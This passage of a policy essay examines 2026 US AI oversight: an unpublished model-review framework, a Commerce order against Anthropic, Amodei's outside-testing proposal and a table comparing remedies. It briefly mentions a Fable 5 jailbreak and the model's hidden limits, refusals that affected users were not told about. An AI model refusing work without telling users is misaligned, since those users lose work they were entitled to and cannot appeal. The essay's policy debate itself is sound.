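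Sacks may have been right about the danger, and if so, acting within hours was reasonable. But urgency doesn't explain why the government still hadn't published its evidence after the models came back, or why it had nothing milder than a ban on every foreign user. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for evaluating models and of proportionate remedies when officials find a problem.

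### Licensing in practice

Agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the talks didn't know its contents. According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers would have to store a model securely during the 30-day review, limit their employees' access to it and log who used it, and officials from several parts of the government would take part. It remained unclear who the trusted partners would be.

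In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. His longer version, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes what happened. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. No rule required OpenAI to do this, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

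Conner works for a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes Trump, and his worst examples are hypothetical, such as the president giving one political party early access to a new model. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June. "Licensing" may even be too generous a term, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the requirements and appeal against a refusal, while a developer outside the talks could do neither.

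An article in Semafor partly defended the secrecy, arguing that the government doesn't yet have a finished method to hide. That is a fair reason to keep the details provisional, but not to conceal which abilities trigger a review, how long the review can last or who takes part. The government can publish those rules and revise them later.

The framework also misses many models that might be dangerous. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models whose makers want to be in the government's "good graces", and that it doesn't restrict open models after their release. If a Chinese developer releases an equally capable open model, the review delays American users' access to the closed one and protects very little.

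### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In June, Amodei proposed compulsory testing of AI models by qualified outsiders for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Under his proposal, the government could block any model the testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later, Commerce sent a letter using such a power against his company.

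In November Amodei outlined fuller legislation in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading AI companies would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

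Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it regulates, often because they helped design the rules and can bear the expense more easily than smaller rivals. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million per model, that adds 1% to a $2 billion training budget and 40% to a $50 million one. A company that supplies the regulator's expertise may also influence what counts as dangerous.

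The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. The fixed cost could entrench large companies unless the law exempts developers well behind the frontier. The mandatory wait would do nearly the opposite, because it would slow whichever company has the strongest model while its rivals catch up. It would also address much of Howard's complaint about Fable 5, since it restricts what a leading lab does with its own best model.

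The unpublished framework is at least as open to capture. Officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, while companies that weren't invited to the meetings had to guess the rules. A statute doesn't remove the influence of large companies, but smaller competitors can read the draft, object to it and later challenge it in court.

### Companies, governments and shared decisions

Under a shared system, companies could still act quickly on their own products, but no single body would write the standard, judge the evidence and hear the appeal. The Atlantic Council proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that already tests models, evaluate a model first. The Commerce Department could then restrict the model only on the centre's written finding. Congress would receive the reasons within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless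 the government produced new evidence. Conner would add review by the courts.

| Condition | Fable 5's hidden limits | The Commerce order | A shared system under a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | A paragraph in a 319-page document | No evidence published | Public criteria and a written finding |
| Notice | None to the user affected | As little as 90 minutes for Anthropic | A set notice period, shorter in an emergency |
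| Appeal | Impossible for users who didn't know | Private talks with the government, or a lawsuit | A separate authority, then a court |
| Outside checking | Public criticism after the launch | No independent finding published | An evaluator with no power to enforce |
| Expiry or review | None announced | None announced | 30 days, unless renewed with new evidence |

Anthropic corrected its mistake in a day, while the government took 19 days. Goodwill may have played a part, but Anthropic also had angry customers who could leave, whereas nobody could choose a different Commerce Department. This is another reason to let companies decide on ordinary refusals, with visible notices and some outside auditing, and to hold government orders to a much higher standard.

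Fable 5's shutdown lasted less than 30 days, so the Atlantic Council's 30-day limit would not have helped its users. A quick appeal would have helped more. For reviews before release, De Mooy proposes that the model be released if the deadline passes, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This guards against officials who never decide, but it could let a dangerous model through because an evaluator was short of staff.

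Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are developing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and Anthropic has published a draft and invited criticism. If the scale had existed on 12 June, the argument could at least have been about a score. But these companies are drafting a scale that would be used to judge their own products, and Amazon, whose researchers reportedly found the Fable 5 jailbreak, is a major investor in Anthropic. Outside researchers and government evaluators should therefore have a say in the scores.

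The Center for AI Standards and Innovation isn't ready for the role the Atlantic Council gives it. The Council itself describes the center as underfunded and without a confirmed director. De Mooy reports that, days after the June order, the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. Unless Congress protects the center's budget and right to publish, the administration would determine how independent its written findings are.
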